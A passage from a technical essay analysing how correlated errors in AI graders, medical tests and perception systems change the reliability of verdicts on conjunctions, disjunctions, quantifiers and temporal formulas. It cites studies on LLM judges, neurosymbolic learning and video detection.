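If neither atom holds, the grader misses the violation only when it misjudges both, so coinciding errors make a miss five times as likely. If both hold, misjudging either one is enough to fail a tidy kitchen, and misjudging the other as well doesn't change the verdict. If only one holds, misjudging the atom that doesn't hold produces a wrong pass, but misjudging the other as well makes the verdict correct again.

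Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic when they combine two tests for one disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased subjects that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy ones that test negative. If a diagnosis requires both tests to be positive, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, gives

$$Se=Se_1Se_2+\mathrm{Cov}_{+},\qquad Sp=1-\big[(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)+\mathrm{Cov}_{-}\big],$$

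with one covariance for infected animals and another for healthy ones. A grader may need two as well, because its false accepts could cluster while its false rejects don't. Most calculations in medicine leave both covariances out. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, explain that independence simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other.

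*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 1,309 patients who each took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If these errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Phi was 0.479, close to the figure for the invented kitchen.

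### Three violated atoms and a blind spot

Phi describes only two atoms at a time, so for longer formulas we need a model of how the errors cluster. Reliability engineers have a simple one for common cause failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen define in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as several failures with one shared cause. They date the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 reactor safety study. Common cause failures can defeat redundancy. For example, a backup pump doesn't help if the same flood stops both pumps.

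Suppose an item falls in a blind spot with probability $b$, and every verdict on it is then wrong. Outside the blind spot, each verdict is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others. The error rate $p$ of one atom and the chance that $k$ verdicts are all wrong are

$$p=b+(1-b)q,\qquad P(\text{all }k\text{ wrong})=b+(1-b)q^k.$$

To get phi, note that the error probability is 1 with probability $b$ and $q$ otherwise, so its variance across items is $b(1-b)(1-q)^2$. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ and using $1-p=(1-b)(1-q)$ gives

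$$\phi=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose the robot's battery dies early, leaving the stove on, the cup on the floor and a knife at the table edge. All three atoms fail, and the grader falsely accepts each of them 10% of the time. Under independence it passes this kitchen with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If half of those errors come from a blind spot that contains 5% of pictures, then $q$, the error rate on each atom outside the blind spot, is 0.05/0.95, about 5.3%. The grader then passes the kitchen with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, about 5.0%, and phi is about 0.47. The pass probability is about fifty times the independence estimate, even though the error rate on each atom is still 10%.

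Adding more atoms widens the gap. The table below compares this blind spot with the glare from earlier, where the grader errs on each atom with probability 0.7 in a tenth of the pictures and 1/30 in the rest.

| Violated atoms | Independence | Blind spot, phi 0.47 | Glare, phi 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
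| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.0% | 0.28% |

With a blind spot that spoils every verdict, the chance of a missed violation never drops below 5%, however many atoms fail. With glare, it keeps falling, because each extra failing atom gives the grader another 30% chance to notice something wrong. The two columns have almost the same phi and the same per-atom error rate, but their chances of a missed violation for ten atoms differ by a factor of about 18. So an estimate of phi from pairs of atoms can show that the independence estimate is wrong, but it doesn't determine the error rate of a long formula.

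### Ten atoms that all hold

The bias goes the other way when the specification is satisfied. Suppose it has ten atoms, all of them hold, and the grader falsely rejects each one 5% of the time. Under independence the grader passes the item with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. With a blind spot that contains 3% of items, $q$ is 0.02/0.97, about 2.1%, and the chance of a correct pass is

$$(1-b)(1-q)^{10}=0.97\times0.979^{10}\approx 78.8\%.$$

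Phi is about 0.59 here. If errors were independent, the grader would falsely reject 40% of satisfactory items, but it rejects only 21% because the errors are concentrated on a few items that it would have failed anyway. An engineer who worked backwards from the observed 78.8% pass rate on satisfactory items and assumed independence would conclude that the grader falsely rejects each atom 2.4% of the time, which is less than half the true rate.

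An overall accuracy figure can hide both effects. If half the kitchens satisfy every atom of the three-atom specification with 10% errors and the other half violate every atom, 13.6% of the final verdicts are wrong when errors are independent. With the 5% blind spot, 12.1% are wrong, so the grader looks slightly better. But the share of passed kitchens that are violations rises from about one in 730 to one in 17.

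These two cases are simple because the atoms all hold or all fail. Many real violations break only one atom, and the result depends on what the grader does in its blind spot. Suppose one atom of ten fails and the error rate is 5% on every atom. If the errors are independent, the grader has a 3.2% chance of missing the violation. If every verdict is wrong in a 3% blind spot, the chance falls to 1.7%, because the grader then rejects the nine atoms that hold and the item correctly fails. If the grader instead answers yes to everything in the blind spot, with the same 5% error rate on every atom, the chance rises to 4.2%.

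In this last version, phi between the failing atom and any of the others is slightly negative, since a yes is wrong for one and right for the other. Because this makes phi hard to interpret across atoms with different truth values, it is easier to hold the truth values fixed and look at the verdicts. An item passes when every verdict is yes. If the grader tends to answer yes to everything on some items and no to several atoms on others, all-yes items are more common than the product predicts, whether or not they should pass. Assuming independence then overestimates false alarms and underestimates missed violations. The exception is a blind spot that turns some verdicts from yes to no and others from no to yes, as when glare hides both a flame and a cup.

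### "Or", "not" and "neither … nor"

Negation doesn't change the correlation if the logic applies it after the grader has answered. "Not stove off" reverses the grader's verdict on "stove off", so it is wrong on exactly the same pictures. False accepts become false rejects, but phi stays the same. Asking the grader a negated question can change phi, because that question is a new atom with its own errors.

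The results for "or" follow from those for "and", since "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false. Suppose two atoms each have a 10% error rate, and their errors are correlated so that both verdicts are wrong in 5% of pictures. Compared with independent errors, the formula-level error rate changes as follows.

| Formula | Both atoms hold | Only one holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|
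| A and B | 19% → 15% | 9% → 5% | 1% → 5% |
| A or B | 1% → 5% | 9% → 5% | 19% → 15% |
| Neither A nor B | 1% → 5% | 9% → 5% | 19% → 15% |

"Or" and "neither … nor" have the same error rates because one is the negation of the other. But when both atoms hold, the 5% error rate is a false-reject rate for "or" and a false-accept rate for "neither … nor". If a specification says that neither a flame nor smoke is visible, a grader that misses both in the same pictures will pass a picture showing both five times as often as it would if its errors were independent.

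The stool tests show the effect of correlation on "or". Before using the second round of results, Fanshawe and colleagues calculated the accuracy of investigating anyone with at least one positive test, assuming that the second test was as accurate as the first and independent of it. Sensitivity would rise from 0.900 to 0.990, and specificity would fall from 0.901 to 0.811. In the actual results, sensitivity stayed at 0.900 and specificity fell only to 0.864. The second test found no extra cancers because the one patient with cancer whom the first test missed tested negative again. There were only ten patients with cancer, so the sensitivity is very uncertain, but the specificity comes from 1,299 people.

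*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) traces a language model's errors on simple answers through the logical operators that join them. Each question had four options, each joining two simple answers with "and", "or" or "neither … nor", and exactly one option was correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored each simple answer in a separate prompt. A solver then chose the most plausible set of true and false answers that left exactly one option correct. On the paper's two benchmarks, the model judged 83.0% and 82.4% of the simple answers correctly, and the model and solver together chose the right option 75.8% and 72.3% of the time.

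One question was about what could have a hot handle. The model gave high scores to a metal saucepan (0.981), but also to a plastic container (0.917) and a glass jar (0.877), which are both wrong according to the answer key. These false accepts did not cause an error when the correct option was "metal saucepan or baking tray". In the "and" version, the system chose "metal saucepan and plastic container" over the correct pair. In a version with mixed operators, the correct option was "neither glass jar nor plastic container", and the two false accepts together ruled it out.

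Junias and Pacheco conclude that "or" can tolerate a wrong atom, while one error can undo "and" or "neither … nor". This is true of the correct options, the only ones they examined. A false "or" is as fragile as a true "and", because a single false accept makes it pass. The errors in the example also seem to share a cause, since a loose reading of "could" would make several unsuitable objects acceptable at once. But they didn't measure how often errors on one question coincide. We can't infer this from the accuracies either, because the solver changes some atomic answers to make exactly one option correct.

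There were signs of a bias shared by the atoms. If all the scores for a question are too high, options with the same operator gain about equally and the ranking hardly changes. When a question mixes operators, the same bias favours "and" and "or" over "neither … nor". Adjusting each score relative to the others in its question raised macro-F1, a measure close to accuracy on this task, by 4.9 and 11.2 points on the mixed questions of the two benchmarks. On questions with a single operator, the gain was never more than 1.7 points.

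Junias and Pacheco also tried multiplying the scores as if they were independent probabilities. On the first benchmark, this did about as well as the solver for "and" (72.7 against 72.4) but much worse for "or" (74.2 against 85.2). The solver did better because it used the fact that exactly one option was correct, and specifications rarely guarantee this. The comparison also doesn't test the independence assumption, because a product can rank four options correctly even if its values are far from the true probabilities.

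### Scores between 0 and 1

Many systems keep the grader's scores and combine them with a minimum or an average. Correlation then affects how far the combined score tends to lie from the truth and how much it varies. Let $n$ atoms all have the true score $s$, and let the grader's score for each be $s$ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors of any two atoms, which plays the role that phi plays for yes-or-no verdicts. When $\rho$ isn't negative, we can build such scores from a shared part $W$ and a private part $V_i$ for each atom, all of them independent standard normal variables:

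$$S_i=s+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,V_i\right).$$

The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it moves the minimum by that amount too and causes no bias. Only the private parts pull the minimum below the true score. If $m_n$ and $v_n$ are the mean and variance of the largest of $n$ independent standard normal variables, then

$$\mathbb E[\min_i S_i]-s=-\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\min_i S_i)=\sigma^2\big[\rho+(1-\rho)v_n\big].$$

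The average has no bias, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S)=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

For ten atoms, $m_n$ is about 1.54 and $v_n$ about 0.34. With a true score of 0.7 and $\sigma$ of 0.1, this gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Mean of the minimum | Standard deviation of the minimum | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.546 | 0.059 | 0.032 |
| 0.25 | 0.567 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
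| 0.5 | 0.591 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Positive correlation makes the minimum less biased and more variable. If the errors are independent, the minimum of ten scores is 0.154 too low on average, and a designer might lower the pass mark by that much to compensate. But if $\rho$ is 0.5, the bias is only 0.109, so the new pass mark is too lenient by 0.045. The same mistake occurs in the yes-or-no case, where assuming independence exaggerates false alarms. The bias is largest when the true scores are equal. If one atom's true score is far below the rest, the minimum is nearly always that atom's score, so errors on the other atoms hardly affect it.

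Correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging many atoms. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average of ten atoms is as variable as the average of 1.8 independent atoms, and the average of a hundred is as variable as that of just under 2 independent atoms.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, turn this variance into a bound on wrong decisions. Their judge compares two replies on $m$ written criteria, and the sum of the criteria decides which reply wins. Each criterion's vote is +1 or −1 and points towards the better reply by $\mu$ on average, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two criteria. The sum then has mean $m\mu$ in the right direction and variance $\sigma^2[m+(m^2-m)\rho]$. A standard bound on the tails of a distribution gives

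$$P(\text{wrong winner})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right).$$

If each criterion favours the better reply 75% of the time, then $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.75. Without correlation, the upper bound on the error rate is 19% for ten criteria and less than one in ten million for a hundred. When $\rho$ is 0.3, the bound is 64% for ten criteria and 58% for a hundred, and it stays above 57% however many criteria are added. The real error rate may be much lower than these bounds.

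The bound applies to sums, not to a strict "and" or a minimum. Its noise also includes cases where the judge grades a criterion correctly but the criterion favours the worse reply, so $\rho$ isn't purely a correlation between grading errors. The derivation also uses the ordinary variance, which is safe only if large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Rare errors shared by every criterion can break this condition. For example, if all criteria are wrong on the same 0.1% of comparisons and right on the rest, the judge picks the wrong winner 0.1% of the time, but the formula gives a "bound" below 10⁻⁵⁰.

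Shen and colleagues used the theory to give less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%. Weights proposed by a language model reached 72.4%, which is about three fewer correct pairs out of 350. The correlations used to set Shen and colleagues' weights include real relationships between the criteria, so the gain doesn't show how much of the correlation came from grading errors.

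### Both or neither

Multiplication also limits what a system can represent about a single picture. Suppose a picture is so blurred that it could equally well show the kitchen before or after the robot tidied it. Neither atom holds before the tidying, when the stove is on and the cup is on the floor, and both hold afterward. Each atom should score 0.5, and so should their conjunction, but the product is 0.25. Multiplication also assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the two states in which only one atom holds, although neither state is possible here.

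No other pair of scores solves this. If the atoms have scores $a$ and $c$, ruling out the mixed states requires $a(1-c)=0$ and $(1-a)c=0$, which is true only if both scores are 0 or both are 1. The product can therefore represent certainty that both atoms hold or certainty that neither does, but not uncertainty between the two. The same dependence between the atoms also correlates the grader's errors. If the grader answers yes to both atoms on pictures like this one, each answer is wrong exactly when its atom fails, and because the atoms hold or fail together, the two errors always coincide.

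*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limit in neurosymbolic learning, which trains neural networks using logical rules. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A network trained to satisfy this rule should be able to stay unsure whether only red, only green or neither is on. With independent scores, the probability that both are on is the product of the two scores, which is zero only if one of them is zero. Training therefore pushes the network to assign one lamp a probability of zero without any evidence about which.

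They prove that, for every rule, a product of scores satisfies the rule with certainty only if some of its scores are exactly 0 or 1 and those values guarantee the rule whatever the remaining atoms do. For "not both", it is enough that one lamp is certainly off. For a rule that says two atoms must match, both scores must be 0 or 1, so no uncertainty can remain.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagreed. They trained networks on the traffic-light problem, using handwritten ones and zeros for lamps that were on and off, and saw no such bias. In their view, the earlier work had used a truncated training objective that included only examples obeying the rule. Theirs also included violations, where both lamps were on. A network that output one joint distribution over the four combinations did worse. On inputs that obeyed the rule, it favoured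 the same permitted combination whichever one it was shown.

In reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) used a problem in which the network sees two digits and is told only whether they differ. This is less help than the traffic-light rule gives. An example that breaks that rule reveals both digits, since both must be ones, so the network can learn what a one looks like and then work out the zeros. All 20 training runs on the new problem learned to tell whether the digits differed, but 11 of them read every one as a zero and every zero as a one. In those runs both atomic verdicts were wrong and the formula's verdict was right, because swapping ones and zeros doesn't change whether two digits differ.

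The swap couldn't be detected from the training data, so the best a network could do was give each of the two readings a probability of 0.5. Independent scores can't do this, because setting each digit to 0.5 spreads the probability over all four combinations and makes the answer to the actual question no better than a random guess. A network with a joint output managed it, but only with a training objective that rewarded spreading probability over the permitted combinations. On the traffic-light problem the independent network did better, getting 99.9% of digits right against 69.3% for the joint network under the ordinary objective. So Faronius and Dos Martires were right about the problem they tested, but their result doesn't show that independence is harmless in general.

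In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call independence "a modelling choice". Some neurosymbolic systems represent dependence between atoms directly. Others start from independent random choices but let several atoms depend on the same choice. Marra and colleagues accept that the results on uncertainty apply where a system imposes independent scores, but reject applying them to the whole field.

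The two positions are compatible. For the blurred kitchen, we can add a variable $z$ for whether the robot has finished, and write

$$P(A,B)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(A\mid z)\,P(B\mid z).$$

Given $z$, both atoms are certain, so multiplying them is valid, and summing over $z$ gives the conjunction its correct probability of 0.5. The blind spot in the common-cause model is the equivalent variable for errors. NeuS-V and the earlier video checkers multiply their atom scores without such a variable, so the limit applies to them. The bias in training matters less for these systems because their graders are already trained, but it could return when a formula is the training objective.

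## What changes when the formula says "for all", "there exists" or "always"?

A quantifier applies one predicate to many objects or moments, called its *instances*. If every jar in a pantry must have its lid on and there are a hundred jars, the grader answers the same question a hundred times about one photograph. Unlike the stove and the cup, which called for two different judgements, the jars share any flaw in the judgement itself, as well as the light and the camera distance. A grader that mistakes a clear glass lid for an open top can do so on every jar with such a lid. Errors can therefore cluster across a quantifier's instances as well as across predicates.

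### A hundred jars in one photograph

The *beta-binomial model* gives each item $x$ its own error rate $e(x)$ and assumes that, given the item, errors on its instances are independent. The rates come from a beta distribution, which has density on $[0,1]$ proportional to $e^{\alpha-1}(1-e)^{\beta-1}$. Medical statisticians use the model for repeated observations of one person. *Migraine day frequency in migraine prevention*, for example, groups 28 days by patient because one patient's days tend to resemble each other.

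The mean error rate is $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the correlation between the error indicators of two instances on the same item, so it is phi for one predicate applied twice. Both instances have the error rate $e(X)$ and there is no within-item term, so their covariance is the variance of $e(X)$:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(e(X)\big)}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

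When $\rho$ is 0, all photographs are equally hard. When it is close to 1, the grader gets nearly every photograph either entirely right or entirely wrong. (Some statistical software reports a different intraclass correlation, which refers to an unobserved continuous scale behind the yes-or-no outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using it directly in sample-size calculations, and it doesn't belong in the formulas here either.)

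A photograph with error rate $e$ has no errors in $n$ instances with probability $(1-e)^n$. Multiplying the beta density by this factor gives another beta density, with $\beta+n$ in place of $\beta$, so the average is a ratio of the two normalising constants. The same step with $e^n$ gives the chance of $n$ errors in $n$. Both ratios simplify to products:

$$P(\text{no error})=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i},\qquad P(n\text{ errors})=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

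Suppose all hundred jars have their lids on, the grader falsely rejects each one 2% of the time on average, and $\rho$ is 0.2. Then $\alpha$ is 0.08 and $\beta$ is 3.92. Each factor in the first product is the chance that the next verdict is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The first factor is 0.98 and the hundredth is 0.9992, because 99 correct verdicts are good evidence that the photograph is easy. The grader has a 76% chance of getting all hundred right, compared with 13% if its errors were independent.

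The same calculation covers a false "there exists". No jar in this pantry is missing its lid, but a single mistake is enough for the grader to report that one is. It does so in 24% of photographs, compared with 87% if its mistakes were independent. The average is two mistakes per photograph in both cases, but correlated mistakes are concentrated in fewer photographs, with an average of about eight in each photograph that has any.

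When a "for all" is violated, correlated errors make the grader more likely to miss the violation. Suppose every jar on a shelf must be closed, but all five are open, and the grader misses each open jar 10% of the time. With $\rho$ at 0.3, it misses all five with probability 0.8%. Assuming independence gives 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 800.

### When more instances stop helping

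If errors are independent given the item, the chance that all $n$ verdicts are wrong is the average of $e(X)^n$ over items, where $e(X)$ is the grader's error rate on item $X$. As $n$ grows, $e(X)^n$ shrinks to zero for every item with an error rate below 1 and stays at 1 for the rest. The average therefore falls towards the share of items with an error rate of 1, and never below it. A photograph whose jars are too small for the image encoder to resolve could be one of these items, and adding more jars to it wouldn't help.

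The beta distribution has no total blind spot, because it gives no items an error rate of exactly 1. The table below compares it with the common-cause model from the previous section, in which 3.2% of items are in the blind spot. Both models have a miss rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

| Open jars, all missed | Independence | Beta-binomial | Total blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
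| 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.002% | 3.2% |

The two models agree exactly for one or two jars, but for a hundred jars they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Many specifications require only that a condition hold in at least $k$ of $n$ instances. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic that can express such counts over a series of outputs, and its worked example explicitly assumes that the outputs are independent. Counting does not remove a blind spot, because a majority vote over many instances goes wrong on the items where $e(x)$ is above one half, just as it did with repeated calls on one picture. In the beta-binomial example with 10% errors, a majority of five verdicts is wrong 6.4% of the time, compared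 with 0.9% under independence. As the number of verdicts grows, the majority's error rate falls only to about 4.5%.

Rules with a low threshold can be even more sensitive to correlation. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person on 1,000 attributes, with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match on each, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has about 5 matches on average. If matches are independent, the system flags 0.023% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of a million. In a beta-binomial model with the same mean, an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 9.4%. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand verdicts that are each wrong 0.5% of the time, although Pollanen's matches are real coincidences, not errors. As a rough guide, correlation makes an error count more likely to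 reach a threshold well above its average and less likely to reach one below it. In the example of the hundred jars, two errors were expected and one was enough to cause a false alarm, so correlation made a false alarm less likely.

Nested quantifiers can combine both effects. Suppose a building must have at least one of its three fire exits clear in every frame of a ten-frame recording. All three are blocked throughout, and the grader wrongly calls each exit clear 5% of the time. The chance that the grader passes the recording depends on how its errors repeat across exits and frames.

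| How the errors behave | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| Independent across exits and frames | about 3 in a billion |
| Same in every frame, independent across exits | 14% |
| Same in every frame and at every exit | 5% |

When the model repeats its mistakes across frames, a false pass becomes more likely, because "in every frame" needs a mistake each time. Repeating mistakes across exits has the opposite effect, since one mistake is enough to satisfy "at least one". Complete dependence is therefore not the worst case here, and a single correlation figure for the whole formula would not be enough to calculate the risk.

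### Frames that repeat each other

With "always" and "eventually", the instances are frames. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, but adjacent frames are nearly identical. Some causes of error last for a whole clip. *TRoVe* (2025) describes a video model, VideoCLIP-XL, that systematically misclassifies the action "swinging on something" when there are trees in the scene. Other causes last for part of a clip. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) examines a surveillance recording in which a group of people walks into a dark area, where the detector undercounts them much more often. That one dark area causes errors across several people and many frames.

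The beta-binomial model suits causes that last for a whole clip, because it makes any two frames equally correlated, however far apart. For causes that come and go, a simple alternative is a Markov chain with two states, in which the grader is either right or wrong. Let $r$ be the correlation between errors in consecutive frames. After a wrong verdict the next is wrong with probability $p+r(1-p)$, and after a right one with probability $p(1-r)$. Hence

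$$P(\text{no error})=(1-p)\big[1-p(1-r)\big]^{n-1},\qquad P(\text{all wrong})=p\,\big[p+r(1-p)\big]^{n-1}.$$

With an error rate of 2% per frame, the chance of no error in 300 frames is 0.2% if errors are independent. With $r$ at 0.95, the chance is 73%, about the same as for 16 independent frames. Assuming independence therefore greatly underestimates how likely a true "always" is to pass.

The effective number of frames depends on the question. For an average over frames, this correlation multiplies the variance by about $(1+r)/(1-r)$, which is 39, so the 300 frames count as about 8. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) considers a correlation of 0.99 between successive position errors, which makes the correct confidence interval for the average over 1,000 scans thirteen times as wide as the one that assumes independence. One value of $r$ probably won't fit all footage.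 In *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), the correlation time of a per-frame score was about 6 frames in one video and 47 in another, although that score measured image quality, not grading errors.

The video checkers described earlier multiply probabilities across frames. Choi and colleagues tested theirs partly on videos made by stitching together unrelated still images. A mistake should be less likely to recur from frame to frame in such a video than in real footage, so these videos are an easy test of multiplying across time.

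*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) multiplies probabilities in the same way for a car that must stop beside a stationary pedestrian. At each step, a classifier labels the pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. From its top speed, the car stops in the right place only if the classifier doesn't report an empty sidewalk at any of the first nine steps and labels the pedestrian correctly at the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9% (the paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895). If the classifier instead gave the same label at all ten steps, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time. The true figure probably lies between these, since the view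 changes as the car approaches.

Persistent errors are dangerous when harm requires several in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 5% of frames, the chance of missing it in every frame of a given run of 14 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ under independence, but 1.4% with $r$ at 0.9. *The missing link* (2021) calls for a self-driving car's safety case to include an explicit formula linking single-frame error rates to error sequences, and notes that the link can change with conditions such as rain.

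Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a two-state chain to hide the car in front from a simulated self-driving car. Once the car in front was visible about 75% of the time, further increases didn't reduce collisions. The length of the gaps in visibility mattered much more. In a second scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, frequent brief losses of tracking were also dangerous, because the system couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed. Since the researchers chose the gaps themselves, the experiment shows how persistent errors can affect collisions, but not how common such errors are.

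Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied real detectors on recorded drives. In one recording, the detector misses a distant car for three time steps and then finds it again. A tracker that starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, would lower that probability to 11% after the third miss. If it allowed for persistent misses, it would lower the probability only to 87.5%. In another scene, the detector repeatedly mistakes a group of objects (a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles) for a car, with a confidence of only about 15% each time. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such reports as independent raises the probability that the car exists to 99.8%, because it counts the same mistake four times.

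Allowing for persistent false detections raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector, and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a lightweight one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points. These results are good indirect evidence that false detections persist, but weaker evidence about misses, because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden from view.

### What smoothing removes and what it leaves

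Some errors do vanish after a frame or two. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector finds in all but a few frames, sometimes with no visible reason for the misses. The detector itself can cause a miss, because its score can drop when the object moves from one of the detector's reference boxes to the next. Smoothing across frames works well against this kind of flicker. For example, *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) describes a system that discards any detected object lasting fewer than five frames. But the signpost that looks like a car for fifty frames passes this test.

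Colonoscopy data are unusually detailed because researchers have labelled long videos frame by frame. In *Real-time detection of colon polyps during colonoscopy using deep learning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2020) smoothed a polyp detector's output by taking the median score over several frames. With a 13-frame window, this means requiring a detection in at least 7 frames.

| | No smoothing | Median of 13 frames | Independence estimate for 13 frames |
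|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 12.3% | 6.3% | 0.04% |
| Missed polyp frames | 12.3% | 10.1% | 0.04% |

Smoothing halved the false positives, but it would have cut them more than three-hundredfold if errors in different frames were independent. It removed less than a fifth of the misses. Some of the remaining errors may come from windows that mix frames with and without a polyp as it enters or leaves view, but this could hardly explain differences of more than a hundredfold. Widening the window to 21 frames lowered the false-positive rate only to 5.4%. Lee and colleagues list debris, reflections and collapsed bowel lining among the causes, and all of these can stay in view for many frames.

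"Eventually" fares better, since one correct detection is enough. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* summarises an analysis of 111 full-length videos, in which a commercial system detected polyps in 47.7% of the frames that showed them but found all 118 polyps at some point. With independent errors, the first detection would take about two frames on average, or less than a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second, but it took 1.69 seconds, or about 50 frames.

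Most false alarms can be brief even when most wrong verdicts come from persistent mistakes. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* cites a finding that more than 90% of false alarms last less than half a second, and in the 111 videos most lasted only one or two frames. These figures count alarms, whereas Lee and colleagues' rates count frames, so the results don't necessarily conflict. If nine alarms in ten last one frame and the tenth lasts thirty, the long alarms contain 77% of the false-positive frames.

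A similar pattern appears in street video. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, placed simulated robots in recordings of pedestrians and checked whether each robot would stop when someone came within half a metre. The tracker could bridge up to two missed detections in a row. In one scene, with their best method for locating people, the robots failed to stop in 56.7% of unsafe samples and missed 45% of unsafe events entirely (806 of 1,778). An average event lasted 2.8 samples. If all events had that length and misses were independent, the robots would have missed about 20% of them. Part of the difference could come from very short events, which are easier to miss entirely, so the difference alone doesn't measure how persistent the misses are. *Following the Flow* (2026) measures this more directly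 by reporting the longest run of consecutive misses for each target.

Stronger smoothing can miss real objects that the detector picks up only briefly. In the 111 colonoscopy videos, ignoring alarms shorter than six frames would have removed 85.5% of the false alarms, but thresholds above three frames began to miss real polyps, especially flat ones.

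## How strong is the correlation where it has been measured?

Only one of the studies below reports how a grader's errors on different atoms correlate, with an average phi of 0.063 over pairs. None of the main results includes a full table of error correlations for one grader, and none of the studies tests an embedding encoder. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of correlations between scores with no true answers to check them against, accuracies for individual atoms, and success rates of robots whose plans depend on many verdicts.

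### Ten verdicts on each short answer

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has its own checklist of ten claims, and each answer states a random subset of them in the checklist's words. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a sentence about something similar. Because the answers were built this way, the correct verdicts don't depend on human labelling.

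Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged all ten claims for each answer in one reply. The reply contained ten readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 85 of these 1,800 verdicts (4.7%) were wrong. In nearly all the errors, the judge accepted a claim that the answer did not make. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. For example, one answer about refrigerators says that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentions a valve, and the judge still accepted the claim that the liquid passes through an expansion valve.

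The average phi of 0.063 measures the correlation between errors at different positions in the checklist, such as the first claim and the fourth. Each position covers 13 different claims, one for each question that remained in the analysis. The figure therefore reflects both answers on which the grader makes several errors and questions whose claims are hard to judge in any answer. Zhu's figures for how much the number of errors varies between answers help to separate these two effects.

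| How the errors fall | Variance of errors per answer |
|---|---|
| Independently, with the same two error rates for every claim | 0.47 |
| Independently, with each claim's own error rate | 0.59 |
| As observed | 0.72 |

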